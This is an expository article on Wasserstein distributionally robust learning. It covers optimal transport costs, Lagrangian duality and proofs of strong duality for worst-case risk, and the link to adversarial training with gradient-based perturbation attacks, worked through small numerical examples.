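# Wasserstein distributionally robust learning: how worst-case loss becomes a dual problem, and when adversarial training is that dual

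## Worst-case risk, optimal transport and adversarial training

Wasserstein distributionally robust learning is a method of training a statistical model when the training data may not represent future data. Ordinary training fits the model to a sample. The robust method supposes that an adversary can shift the data distribution within a limit, and fits the model to the worst distribution within that limit. The limit applies to the transport cost, which depends on how much probability the adversary moves and how far. Adversarial training, a deep learning technique, has a similar structure. An algorithm searches for a small change to each training example that makes the model's error as large as possible, then trains the model on the changed examples.

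Distributionally robust optimization and adversarial training have separate histories. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the first to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand. They credit Pflug and Wozabal with the first study of limits based on transport cost, in a 2007 paper on choosing investment portfolios. Adversarial training came out of the discovery that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Duality, a standard optimization technique that replaces a limit with a penalty, links the two methods.

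### From average loss to worst-case risk

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the training examples. In supervised learning each is a pair z = (x, y) of an input and a label. The model has parameters θ, and ℓ(θ; z) is its loss on example z. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, solves

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ).

Let P̂ be the distribution that gives each training example probability 1/n. The average above is then the expected loss under P̂, which Wasserstein distributionally robust learning uses as its reference distribution. The model will meet data from some other distribution, and the minimization favours any θ that lowers the average by fitting chance features of the sample. Loss on new data therefore tends to be higher than the training loss. Kuhn and colleagues list several fields' names for this effect, including the optimizer's curse and overfitting.

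Robust optimization, which Soyster proposed in 1973, goes to the other extreme. It drops probabilities altogether and minimizes the worst loss over a set of possible outcomes, so that a freak outcome weighs as much as a common one. Distributionally robust optimization keeps the probabilities and puts the worst case one level up:

minimize over θ: sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)].

Here 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, the family of distributions the trainer wants protection against, and "sup" is the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if there is no largest. For a fixed θ, the inner quantity is the worst-case risk. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the formula reduces to either of two older approaches, depending on the choice of 𝒫. It becomes ordinary stochastic optimization if 𝒫 holds only the true distribution, and robust optimization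 if 𝒫 holds every distribution on the set of possible outcomes.

### The cost of moving probability

A transport cost c(z, ẑ) is the cost of moving one unit of probability from the point ẑ to the point z. It is never negative, it is zero for staying put, and it may be infinite, which forbids the move. To turn P̂ into another distribution P, someone has to decide how much probability goes from each origin to each destination. A coupling records such a plan: it is a joint distribution of original and moved points. Its marginals, the distributions of the original points alone and of the moved points alone, must be P̂ and P. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand and the coupling as instructions for reshaping one pile into the other. The least transport cost is

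OT_c(P, P̂) = inf over couplings of E[c(Z, Ẑ)],

where "inf" is the counterpart of "sup" for smallest values.

The most common choice of c is d^p, where d is a distance and p is at least 1. The p-th root of the least cost is then the p-Wasserstein distance W_p, which has the same units as d. For p = ∞, W_∞ is the smallest number r for which some coupling moves no probability farther than r, ignoring moves of total probability zero. W_p never decreases as p grows, and W_∞ is its limit.

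Take a reference distribution on the real line with probability ½ at 0 and ½ at 10, and compare two altered versions. Distribution A has ½ at 3 and ½ at 10. One transport plan moves the left half from 0 to 3 and leaves the right half in place, for an average distance of ½ × 3 = 1.5. Another moves the left half to 10 and the right half back to 3, for an average distance of 8.5. Both plans are couplings with the correct marginals, and the first attains the infimum. Distribution B has 0.4 at 0 and 0.6 at 10, so the plan with the smallest average distance moves a tenth of the probability from 0 to 10.

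| Altered distribution | W₁ | W₂ | W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: half the probability moves 3 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |
| B: a tenth of the probability moves 10 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 |

Under W₁, B is the closer of the two. Under W₂ the order reverses, because squaring the distances gives long moves more weight. Under W_∞ only the longest move counts, no matter how little probability mass is moved that far. The choice of p therefore determines whether the adversary does better by moving many examples slightly or a few examples far.

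The Wasserstein ambiguity set, or Wasserstein ball, contains every distribution whose least transport cost from P̂ is at most a budget ρ. Equivalently, it contains every distribution within a radius δ of P̂ in the distance W_p, where ρ = δ^p for finite p. In the table, a W₂ radius of 2.12 corresponds to a budget of 4.5 on the average squared distance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes. At radius zero, the ball contains only P̂, and the problem reduces to ordinary averaging. Once the radius reaches the largest distance between any two possible data points, the ball contains every distribution concentrated on a single point, and the problem becomes robust optimization.

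### Why a Wasserstein ball reaches data that training never saw

The main alternative measures how far P has reweighted P̂, without any notion of distance between data points. Its best-known form is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for discrete distributions is

KL(P, P̂) = Σ P(z) log(P(z) / P̂(z)).

If P puts any probability on a point where P̂ has none, the ratio has a zero in the denominator and the divergence is infinite. A Kullback–Leibler ball of finite radius around the training data therefore contains only distributions on the training examples. The adversary can reweight those examples but cannot add new ones. In the two-point case, distribution B has a divergence of about 0.02 from the reference. Distribution A has infinite divergence, and would even if the left half had moved by 0.001 instead of 3.

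Moving data points a tiny distance barely changes a distribution in Wasserstein distance, so the transport version is relevant to adversarial examples, which are new points close to old ones. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) states that a Wasserstein ball includes distributions with different support (the set of points that carry probability) and so "allows (in a sense) robustness to unseen data". The qualification "in a sense" is fair, because the ball covers unseen points only as far as its radius allows, and which points count as near depends on the cost function the trainer chose.

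The contrast does not extend to every divergence. If the two arguments of the Kullback–Leibler divergence are swapped, the ball can contain distributions with new points. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Kuhn and colleagues show that it is both a divergence and the least transport cost when every move has a cost of one, whatever its length. Under that cost, changing one pixel of a photograph counts as much as replacing the photograph with noise.

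*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares the worst-case demand distributions from a Wasserstein ball and a Burg-entropy ball (Kullback–Leibler divergence with its arguments exchanged). The Wasserstein ball gave the expected shapes. The Burg-entropy ball gave a distribution that was broken into separate pieces and lacked the expected symmetry. This is a numerical illustration judged by intuition about plausible demand, so it probably should not carry much weight outside such problems. Both families remain in use, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats them as the canonical examples.

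### Fixed-radius adversarial training and its usual attack

Adversarial training starts from single examples and mentions no distributions. In its standard form it solves

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + u, yᵢ).

Adversarial training lets each input move by at most ε in some norm, keeps its label fixed, and minimizes the largest loss that such a move can cause. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) framed this training as robust optimization in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and Sinha and colleagues credit them with observing that earlier attack-based procedures were all attempts to optimize this objective.

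The limit ε applies to each example separately, whereas ρ limits the average distance. In the two-point case, an attacker with ε = 3 can produce distribution A but not B, while setting ρ = 1 allows B but not A.

The difficult part is the inner maximization, the search for the worst u while θ stays fixed. A cheap approximation replaces the loss by its linear approximation at xᵢ and jumps straight to the best point of that. When ε limits the largest change in any coordinate, the jump adds ε to the coordinates where the gradient is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method. The usual stronger attack takes many small steps:

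1. Start at xᵢ, or at a random point within distance ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with θ fixed.
3. Take a short step in the direction that increases the loss. With a limit on each coordinate, this normally means adding or subtracting a fixed step size according to the sign of the gradient.
4. If the new point lies more than ε from xᵢ, replace it with the nearest point that does not. With a limit on each coordinate, this means clipping every coordinate back into its allowed interval.
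5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times and keep the final point.

The training procedure then updates θ by an ordinary gradient step on the loss at that final point. The literature calls the attack projected gradient descent (PGD), although it performs projected gradient ascent on the loss. Practitioners often run it from several random starts and keep the point with the highest loss.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum, because the loss of a neural network is generally not a concave function of its input and the ascent can stop at a lower local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue, largely from experiments, that first-order methods still solve the problem reliably, and they present PGD as the strongest attack that uses only local gradient information. The loss at any point PGD returns is a lower bound on the true maximum, and duality provides upper bounds.

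### Lagrangian duality with one constraint

Consider any problem of the form

maximize f(u) subject to g(u) ≤ ρ.

Let f(u) be the adversary's gain and g(u) the quantity limited to at most ρ. We replace this limit with a penalty of λ ≥ 0 for each unit of g(u) above ρ and a reward at the same rate for each unit below it. The adversary then maximizes the Lagrangian, f(u) + λ(ρ − g(u)). Let D(λ) be its largest value over all u, including those with g(u) > ρ.

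For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least as large as the optimal value of the original problem. If u respects the limit, then ρ − g(u) is zero or positive, so adding λ(ρ − g(u)) to f(u) cannot lower the total, and f(u) is at most the Lagrangian at u. The Lagrangian at u is at most D(λ), because D(λ) is the maximum over a larger set. This holds for every permitted u, including the best one. This result is called weak duality, and it requires no assumptions on f or g, such as smoothness or concavity. The dual problem is to choose the multiplier λ that makes D(λ) smallest, which gives the tightest bound of this kind. Strong duality holds when that bound equals the optimal value of the original problem.

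Maximizing u subject to u² ≤ 4 is a small example of how the dual works. The maximum is 2. For any λ > 0, the Lagrangian u + λ(4 − u²) peaks at u = 1/(2λ), which gives the upper bound D(λ) = 4λ + 1/(4λ). The bound is 4.25 at λ = 1 and 2.9 at λ = 0.1, and it reaches its minimum of exactly 2 at λ = ¼. This best λ is also the adversary's gain per unit of a small increase in budget. If the budget is ρ instead of 4, the maximum is √ρ, which has slope ¼ at ρ = 4.

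Strong duality can fail when each training example must move whole. Suppose there is a single example, with loss 0 at its current point and loss 1 at the only other point. Moving it there has a transport cost of 1, but the budget is ½, so the example must stay where it is and the largest loss is 0. The dual bound is λ/2 + max(0, 1 − λ), whose minimum is ½, at λ = 1, which leaves a gap of ½. The gap closes if the adversary can split the probability, because moving half of it to the other point gives an expected transport cost of ½ and an expected loss of ½.

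Finding the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball is a one-constraint problem of this kind. The unknown u is the distribution P, the gain is the expected loss, and the expense is the least transport cost from P̂. By weak duality, every choice of λ gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The original problem minimizes over θ and maximizes over P. The dual makes training easier because it turns the budget constraint into a minimization over λ, which can be done together with the minimization over θ.

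Four symbols recur in what follows, and they are easy to confuse because the literature calls several of them "the radius" or "the penalty".

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | budget: the limit on average transport cost |
| δ | Wasserstein radius: the same limit as a distance, with ρ = δ^p for finite p |
| ε | perturbation radius: the limit on how far each single example may move |
| λ | multiplier: the price of one unit of transport cost |

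Notation differs between papers. Kuhn and colleagues write r for both the budget and the radius, and Sinha and colleagues write γ for the multiplier.

Fixed-radius adversarial training maximizes the loss separately at each example, with a hard limit ε on the perturbation and no penalty for distance within that limit. The dual of worst-case risk also maximizes separately at each example, but it subtracts λ times the transport cost from the loss instead of imposing a hard limit on distance. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) states that for p = ∞ the worst-case problem and adversarial training are equivalent under mild conditions. For finite p, a limit on the average transport cost and a limit on each example's perturbation allow different distributions, as A and B showed. With neural networks, the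 attack may miss the maximum in either formulation.

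## How the search over distributions becomes one price and one attack per example

For a model with fixed parameters θ, write f(z) for the loss ℓ(θ; z). The worst-case risk at budget ρ is

R(ρ) = sup { E_P[f(Z)] : OT_c(P, P̂) ≤ ρ }.

The unknown P may put probability anywhere in the data space, so the adversary searches an infinite-dimensional set. According to *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015), earlier researchers restricted P to a fixed number of points and let the points move, which gave a finite-dimensional but non-convex problem. The computation was heavy and was not guaranteed to find the global maximum.

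Duality leads to a different problem with the same value. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the penalized adversarial loss at a point ẑ is

φ_λ(ẑ) = sup over z of [ f(z) − λ c(z, ẑ) ].

This is the most an attacker can gain from ẑ when each unit of transport cost takes λ off the gain. The strong duality theorem states that for every budget ρ > 0

R(ρ) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_λ(zᵢ) ].

The only distribution on the right side is that of the training data, and the sum contains one attack per example. By weak duality, the right side is an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every λ. Proving that the two sides are equal at the best λ is harder, and the simplest case is a data space with finitely many points.

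### The linear program and its dual

Suppose that a data point can take only m values, a₁, …, a_m, and that the training examples z₁, …, zₙ are among them. Let c_ij be the transport cost from zᵢ to a_j, and let γ_ij be the probability that the adversary moves along that route. The adversary solves a linear program:

maximize Σᵢⱼ γ_ij f(a_j)

subject to Σⱼ γ_ij = 1/n for every i, Σᵢⱼ γ_ij c_ij ≤ ρ, and γ_ij ≥ 0.

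The numbers γ_ij form a coupling. The program fixes its first marginal, since the probability mass sent from each example must total the 1/n it starts with. No constraint fixes the second marginal, P, because the adversary may choose any P within the transport budget.

To form the dual, attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the budget and a multiplier φᵢ, of either sign, to the constraint that fixes example i's probability. After collecting terms, the Lagrangian is

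λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φᵢ + Σᵢⱼ γ_ij [ f(a_j) − λc_ij − φᵢ ].

The adversary now maximizes this over all γ_ij ≥ 0 with no other restriction. If even one bracket is positive, the adversary can make the corresponding γ_ij as large as it likes, and the bound is infinite and useless. If no bracket is positive, the adversary can do no better than set every γ_ij to zero, and the last sum vanishes. The dual problem is therefore

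minimize λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φᵢ

subject to φᵢ ≥ f(a_j) − λc_ij for all i and j, and λ ≥ 0.

Gao and Kleywegt give the same pair of programs, with unequal weights on the examples, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*.

For a given λ, the best choice of each φᵢ is the smallest value its constraints permit, which is the largest of f(a_j) − λc_ij over all destinations j. This is φ_λ(zᵢ), so the penalized adversarial loss is the optimal dual variable of a marginal constraint. One more unit of probability at zᵢ would raise the adversary's optimal objective by φᵢ, which is the loss at the best destination minus λ times the transport cost of reaching it.

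The examples interact only through λ because the second marginal is free. If the program also fixed how much probability must arrive at each a_j, the dual would have another variable ψ_j for each destination and the constraint φᵢ + ψ_j ≥ f(a_j) − λc_ij. All examples would share the ψ_j, so each attack would depend on the others. Extra constraints on the marginals, which come up later with labels and other fixed quantities, bring back some of this dependence.

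A linear program with an optimal solution has no duality gap. This one has an optimal solution because leaving all the probability in place satisfies every constraint and f takes only finitely many values. The argument doesn't require f to be concave or continuous, but it does require that the adversary can split the probability of a single example, which is also what closed the gap in the earlier case of one example and a budget of ½.

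### Four positions and two examples

Let the possible positions be 0, 1, 2 and 3, with losses 0, 3, 4 and 5, and let the transport cost be the distance moved. The training examples are at 0 and 2, so the ordinary average loss is 2.

When λ = 3, the example at 0 gains nothing by moving, because the loss of 3 at position 1 is cancelled by a penalty of 3 for moving there. The example at 2 has a higher penalized loss if it stays. The average of the two penalized losses is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, which gives the bound 3ρ + 2. The dual objective is piecewise linear in λ, and its slope changes only at λ = 1 and λ = 3, so the minimum is always at one of these values or at zero.

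| Price λ | Best destination from 0 | Best destination from 2 | Upper bound on R(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 2 + 3ρ |
| 1 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 + ρ |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The worst-case risk is the lowest of the three bounds, which is 2.75 at ρ = ¼. The adversary reaches this value by moving half of the first example's probability from 0 to 1, which has an average transport cost of ¼ and raises the average loss by ¾. At ρ = ½, all of that example's probability has moved to 1, and the worst-case risk then rises by only one unit per unit of ρ. At ρ = 2, both examples are at position 3, where the loss is highest, so increasing ρ further does not raise the risk.

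R(ρ) therefore climbs with slope 3, then slope 1, then slope 0, and these slopes are the optimal multipliers. A multiplier of zero means that the budget is already large enough to move every example to the worst point in the data space, so the robust objective no longer depends on where the data are. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) defines the corresponding threshold for a family of losses. For each loss, it takes the average transport cost, under the true data distribution, of moving every point to the nearest point of maximum loss. The smallest of these averages is called the critical radius. If the budget exceeds it, the true worst-case risk of at least one model in the family equals that model's maximum loss. The paper's generalization bounds become vacuous when the budget is too large compared with the critical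 radius.

### Weak duality on a continuous space

Images and measurements usually vary continuously, and then the linear program has infinitely many variables and its duality theorem no longer applies directly. The structure of the dual survives. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, take as a dual candidate any pair (λ, φ) in which λ ≥ 0 is a number, φ is a function on the data space, and

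φ(ẑ) + λ c(z, ẑ) ≥ f(z) for all ẑ and z.

This is the grid constraint with a function in place of the list φ₁, …, φₙ. Now take any coupling of Ẑ and Z with first marginal P̂ and expected cost at most ρ. Then

λρ + E[φ(Ẑ)] ≥ λρ + E[f(Z) − λ c(Z, Ẑ)] = E[f(Z)] + λ(ρ − E[c(Z, Ẑ)]) ≥ E[f(Z)].

The first inequality follows from the constraint on φ at every pair of points, and the last follows from the budget. The expectation of φ on the far left depends only on P̂, because every permitted coupling has P̂ as its first marginal. The left side is therefore a single number that bounds the expected loss under every permitted distribution. For fixed λ, the smallest admissible function is φ_λ, so λ is the only variable left to optimize.

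When P̂ is supported on n examples, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive the same bound from the adversary's side. A coupling then consists of n conditional distributions Q₁, …, Qₙ, where Qᵢ describes where the adversary moves the probability of example i. At a fixed price λ, the adversary chooses each Qᵢ separately to maximize the expected value of f(Z) − λ c(Z, zᵢ). This expected value cannot exceed the supremum of the same expression over single points, and a distribution that puts all its probability on one well-chosen point comes as close to that supremum as desired. The search over each distribution Qᵢ therefore reduces to a search over single points, which is an attack on zᵢ.

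### The general proof

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use only convex duality for functions of one real variable to prove that the best λ closes the gap. They assume that f and c are measurable (regular enough for expectations to make sense), that c is zero when a point does not move, and that the ordinary expected loss under P̂ is not −∞. They treat worst-case risk as a function of the budget, as in the grid example, and recover its graph from the straight lines that lie above it.

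Concavity comes first. Let P₀ be a distribution with transport cost at most ρ₀, let P₁ be one with cost at most ρ₁, and let t lie between 0 and 1. Mix nearly optimal couplings for the two with weights 1 − t and t. The mixture still has first marginal P̂, and its second marginal is (1 − t)P₀ + tP₁. Its expected cost is at most (1 − t)ρ₀ + tρ₁, up to an error that can be as small as desired, and its expected loss is the same weighted average of the two expected losses. Taking the best P₀ and P₁ gives

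R((1 − t)ρ₀ + tρ₁) ≥ (1 − t)R(ρ₀) + tR(ρ₁).

R is therefore concave in the budget ρ whatever the shape of f, even for a neural network, because the mixing is between distributions, not data points. R also never decreases as ρ grows, and it never falls below the ordinary average loss.

Now consider the straight lines of slope λ that lie on or above the graph of R. The lowest of them meets the vertical axis at

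H(λ) = sup over ρ ≥ 0 of [ R(ρ) − λρ ].

Up to signs, H is the Legendre transform of −R, a standard way to describe a function by its supporting lines instead of its values. In the grid example, H(3) = 2, H(1) = 3 and H(0) = 5.

To evaluate H, insert the definition of R. The result is a double supremum of E_P[f(Z)] − λρ, over budgets ρ and over distributions P that the budget can pay for. For a given P, the best ρ is the smallest permitted one, the transport cost of P itself, so

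H(λ) = sup over P of [ E_P[f(Z)] − λ OT_c(P, P̂) ].

The limit on transport cost has turned into a penalty. The transport cost is itself an infimum over couplings, and the minus sign in front of it turns that infimum into a supremum. The search for P and the search for its cheapest coupling merge into one:

H(λ) = sup over couplings with first marginal P̂ of E[ f(Z) − λ c(Z, Ẑ) ].

A second Legendre transform goes back from lines to values. A finite concave function on an interval equals the lower envelope of the lines above it, at least at interior points of the interval. Since R never decreases, lines of negative slope play no part, and for every ρ > 0

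R(ρ) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λρ + H(λ) ].

A finite λ attains the minimum, because H(λ) is never below the ordinary average loss and so λρ + H(λ) grows without limit as λ does. If R is infinite at some budget, then by concavity it is infinite at every positive budget. H is then infinite at every λ, and the equation still holds with both sides infinite.

So far the proof has required no conditions on the data space. But H still contains a search over couplings, and the last step replaces that search with the average of φ_λ.

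### When expectation and supremum can trade places

The replacement needs an equation that Zhang and colleagues call the interchangeability principle:

E[ sup over z of { f(z) − λ c(z, Ẑ) } ] = sup over couplings with first marginal P̂ of E[ f(Z) − λ c(Z, Ẑ) ].

On the left, the attacker sees each original point and picks the best destination for it, while on the right, the attacker commits to one joint plan for all the points. The left side is always at least as large, because no joint plan can do better at any point than that point's best destination. The two sides are equal if a joint plan can come arbitrarily close to the best result at every point.

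With n training examples, measurability is not a concern, because choosing a destination for each example that comes within some small error of its supremum defines the joint plan. A continuous reference distribution has uncountably many origins, and measurability can then fail in two ways. The function φ_λ is a supremum over uncountably many functions, so it may not be measurable, in which case its expectation is undefined. Or near-optimal destinations may exist at every origin without any measurable rule that selects them.

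Zhang and colleagues show that the principle holds for every loss, cost and multiplier that meet their basic assumptions if and only if the space satisfies a measurable-projection condition, which deals with the first problem, and a weak measurable-selection condition, which deals with the second. "Weak" means that the rule may be random and spread the probability of one origin over several destinations. Their proof constructs a nearly optimal plan by sorting the origins into bands of width ε by their value of φ_λ, then sending each origin to a destination whose penalized loss exceeds the bottom of its band. The plan's average penalized loss is therefore at most ε below the optimum. Where φ_λ is infinite, the plan uses destinations with arbitrarily large penalized loss. Both conditions hold on any complete, separable metric space with its usual measurable sets, which includes ordinary Euclidean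 space.

The interchangeability principle is both necessary and sufficient for the strong duality formula to hold at every positive budget. If the principle holds at every λ > 0, replacing H(λ) with the average of φ_λ gives the formula. To show that the principle is necessary, let G(λ) = E[φ_λ(Ẑ)] and suppose that the minimum of λρ + G(λ) over λ equals R(ρ) at every ρ > 0. The minimum of λρ + H(λ) also equals R(ρ). G and H are both convex and lower semicontinuous, and such functions are equal if their Legendre transforms are equal. Therefore G = H, which is the interchangeability principle, and no weaker assumption is enough for the formula to hold at all budgets. This point is theoretical when training on a finite sample, but it explains why proofs for general reference distributions contain so much measure theory.

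### A quadratic loss worked by hand

Take f(z) = z², one training example at z = 1, and transport cost (z − 1)². The ordinary loss is 1. The penalized adversarial loss is

φ_λ(1) = sup over z of [ z² − λ(z − 1)² ].

If λ is 1 or less, the expression has no upper bound. For example, at λ = 1 it equals 2z − 1, which increases without limit as z grows. If λ exceeds 1, the expression is concave in z and has a maximum. Setting the derivative 2z − 2λ(z − 1) to zero gives the attacked point z = λ/(λ − 1), and the maximum value, φ_λ(1), is also λ/(λ − 1).

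The dual problem is to minimize λρ + λ/(λ − 1) over λ > 1. Since λ/(λ − 1) = 1 + 1/(λ − 1), the derivative is ρ − 1/(λ − 1)², and it vanishes at λ = 1 + 1/√ρ. The minimum is

R(ρ) = ρ + √ρ + 1 + √ρ = (1 + √ρ)².

| Budget ρ | Optimal price λ | Attacked point | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 11 | 121 |

At ρ = 1, the adversary moves the example from 1 to 2. This move has a transport cost of 1, which the constraint permits, and produces a loss of 4, which equals the dual bound. Other values of λ give valid but looser bounds. For example, λ = 1.5 and λ = 3 both give 4.5.

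The derivative of (1 + √ρ)² is 1 + 1/√ρ, so the optimal multiplier is again the slope of worst-case risk in the budget. It is very large at small budgets because a small displacement s raises the loss by about 2s but uses only s² of the budget. Doubling a tiny ρ therefore changes the trained objective far more than the small increase in ρ might suggest, which matters when comparing robust models by their budgets.

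### Other proofs of the same equality

Zhang and colleagues' proof came after several longer ones, which differ in their assumptions and in the results they give besides the equality.

| Proof | Reference distribution | Transport cost | Loss | Data space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | Training examples, equal weights | A norm | Largest of finitely many concave functions | Closed convex subset of Euclidean space |
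| Blanchet and Murthy | Any | Lower semicontinuous; zero only for staying put | Upper semicontinuous | Complete separable metric space |
| Gao and Kleywegt | Any with finite p-th moment | p-th power of a distance | Upper semicontinuous | Complete separable metric space |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any, given interchangeability | Any measurable | Any measurable | Any, given interchangeability |

Upper semicontinuity means that the loss at a point is never below a limit of the losses at nearby points, and lower semicontinuity means that it is never above one. The Gao and Kleywegt row describes an early version of their paper. Zhang and colleagues list the published 2023 version as allowing arbitrary losses.

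Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn split the coupling into its n conditional distributions and then exchange the supremum over distributions with the infimum over λ. To justify the exchange, they cite a known duality theorem for moment problems, which optimize over distributions subject to limits on certain expected values. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021), in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*, warn that the conditions of such theorems can be tedious to verify and prone to misinterpretation. A common condition requires the limits to lie in the interior of a certain cone, which usually has no explicit description. They replace this condition with ones that a user can test by solving a convex optimization problem. One is a Slater condition, which requires a candidate solution that strictly satisfies the nonlinear constraints.

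The restriction on the loss in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's theorem is severe for machine learning, since a neural network's loss does not usually have that form, but it makes the worst-case problem easier to compute. They write λ times the norm of z − zᵢ as the largest inner product of z − zᵢ with any vector v whose dual norm is at most λ. Concavity then lets them choose v before z, so each inner supremum becomes a finite set of convex constraints and the whole problem becomes a finite convex program. If the loss is piecewise affine and the transport cost is the 1-norm or the ∞-norm, it is a linear program. The duality theorem alone leaves n maximizations over z, each of which may be hard.

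Blanchet and Murthy wanted to bound quantities such as an insurer's probability of ruin when a tractable process like Brownian motion stands in for the real one. Their data points are entire random paths, so they needed a theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces and arbitrary reference distributions. They proved it by approximating the space with a growing sequence of compact subsets and applying convex duality on vector spaces. They also showed that a permitted coupling and a multiplier λ are both optimal exactly when the coupling sends each original point only to maximizers of f(z) − λ c(z, ẑ) and, if λ is positive, uses the full transport budget.

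Gao and Kleywegt independently published a very similar theorem a few days after Blanchet and Murthy posted theirs. Their proof is constructive. The slope of the dual objective in λ is the budget ρ minus the average transport cost of the attacks. Nearly optimal attacks therefore have an average transport cost of at most about ρ when λ is slightly above its optimal value, and at least about ρ when λ is slightly below it. The two sets of attacks can be mixed so that the average transport cost is exactly ρ, and the expected loss of the mixture approaches the dual value. On the four-position grid with ρ = ¼, the example at 0 stays there if λ is just above 3 and moves to 1 if λ is just below 3. Mixing these two attacks equally gives the worst-case distribution found earlier. This proof is longer than the one using two Legendre transforms, but it shows what the adversary does, including which examples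 it moves.

Blanchet and Murthy objected that the Gao and Kleywegt proof appeared to assume that closed balls are compact. Closed balls are not compact in infinite-dimensional vector spaces, so this assumption would exclude the path spaces they cared about. The theorem still holds, because Zhang and colleagues' argument covers all complete separable metric spaces, including path spaces. For a finite training set and a continuous loss, the last three rows of the table give the same formula, so a reader can use whichever proof is easiest to follow. These results all concern an average transport cost, so p = ∞ needs a separate argument.

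### Zero budget and infinite risk

The theorem excludes ρ = 0, where the formula can fail. Zhang and colleagues give an example on the real line. All of P̂'s mass sits at 0, the transport cost of moving it to z is |z|, and the loss is 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else. With no budget the mass must stay at 0, so R(0) = 0. With any positive budget the adversary can move it off the origin, so R(ρ) = 1. The penalized adversarial loss is 1 at every λ, because the adversary can make the penalty λ|z| arbitrarily small by choosing z close enough to 0. The dual formula therefore gives 1 at ρ = 0, but the true value is 0.

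R is concave on [0, ∞) but jumps at ρ = 0. Any line that lies above the graph for ρ > 0 must, at ρ = 0, exceed R(0) by at least the size of the jump. Slater's condition also fails there, because no distribution has a transport cost strictly below zero. On the finite grid, strong duality holds even at zero budget, because the positive costs have a smallest value and a high enough price therefore makes every move unprofitable.

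The jump that causes the dual to fail at ρ = 0 matters in practice, even though computing an ordinary average doesn't require a dual. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use nearly the same example to show that worst-case risk need not approach the true risk as the radius shrinks. In their version, the true distribution is the point mass at 0, so the sample matches it exactly, yet the robust objective is 1 for every positive radius. A classifier's error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so a data point exactly on the boundary can produce the same behaviour.

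Zhang and colleagues also give a condition that rules the jump out. It requires a continuous concave function ω, with ω(0) = 0, such that

f(z) − f(ẑ) ≤ ω(c(z, ẑ))

for all z and almost every original point ẑ from which z can be reached at finite cost. Averaging over a coupling and using the concavity of ω shows that worst-case risk exceeds the ordinary average by at most ω(ρ), which goes to zero with the budget. In the quadratic example, a displacement of s from 1 raises the loss by s² + 2s, so ω(c) = c + 2√c works. The resulting bound, 1 + ρ + 2√ρ, happens to equal the exact worst-case risk.

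The other limit concerns losses that grow too fast relative to the transport cost. In this example, the loss is still f(z) = z² and all of P̂ is still at 0, but the cost of moving to z is |z| instead of z². Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn let the adversary send a small probability ρ/r to a distant point r and leave the rest in place. The expected cost is (ρ/r) × r = ρ, which the budget allows. The expected loss is (ρ/r) × r² = ρr, which grows without bound as r increases, so the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive budget. The dual is also infinite, since z² − λ|z| has no upper bound at any λ. Strong duality holds, but an infinite risk is useless as a training objective.

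*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* turns this into a criterion. Fix a point z₀ and define the growth rate

κ = limsup of [ f(z) − f(z₀) ] / d(z, z₀)^p as z moves infinitely far from z₀.

Here "limsup" is the largest value that the ratio keeps approaching. The choice of z₀ does not affect κ. If κ is infinite, so is the worst-case risk at every positive budget. If κ is finite, the dual objective is infinite at every λ below κ, so the optimal multiplier is at least κ. In the worked example with squared cost, κ = 1, which is why the calculation needed λ > 1. For a bounded data space, κ is 0 by convention, so images with pixel values between 0 and 1 do not require a positive lower bound on λ.

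Blanchet and Murthy give the corresponding condition for general costs. The worst-case risk is infinite if, for a set of original points ẑ with positive probability, f(z)/(1 + c(z, ẑ)) has no upper bound in z. They suggest using this condition to guide the choice of cost. Zhang and colleagues find the same threshold for the variance of a portfolio's loss, whose worst case over a Wasserstein ball is infinite for 1 ≤ p < 2 and finite at p = 2. On an unbounded data space, the transport cost for squared error therefore needs to grow at least as fast as squared distance in every direction where the error grows quadratically.

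## Classification error: which examples the adversary pays to move

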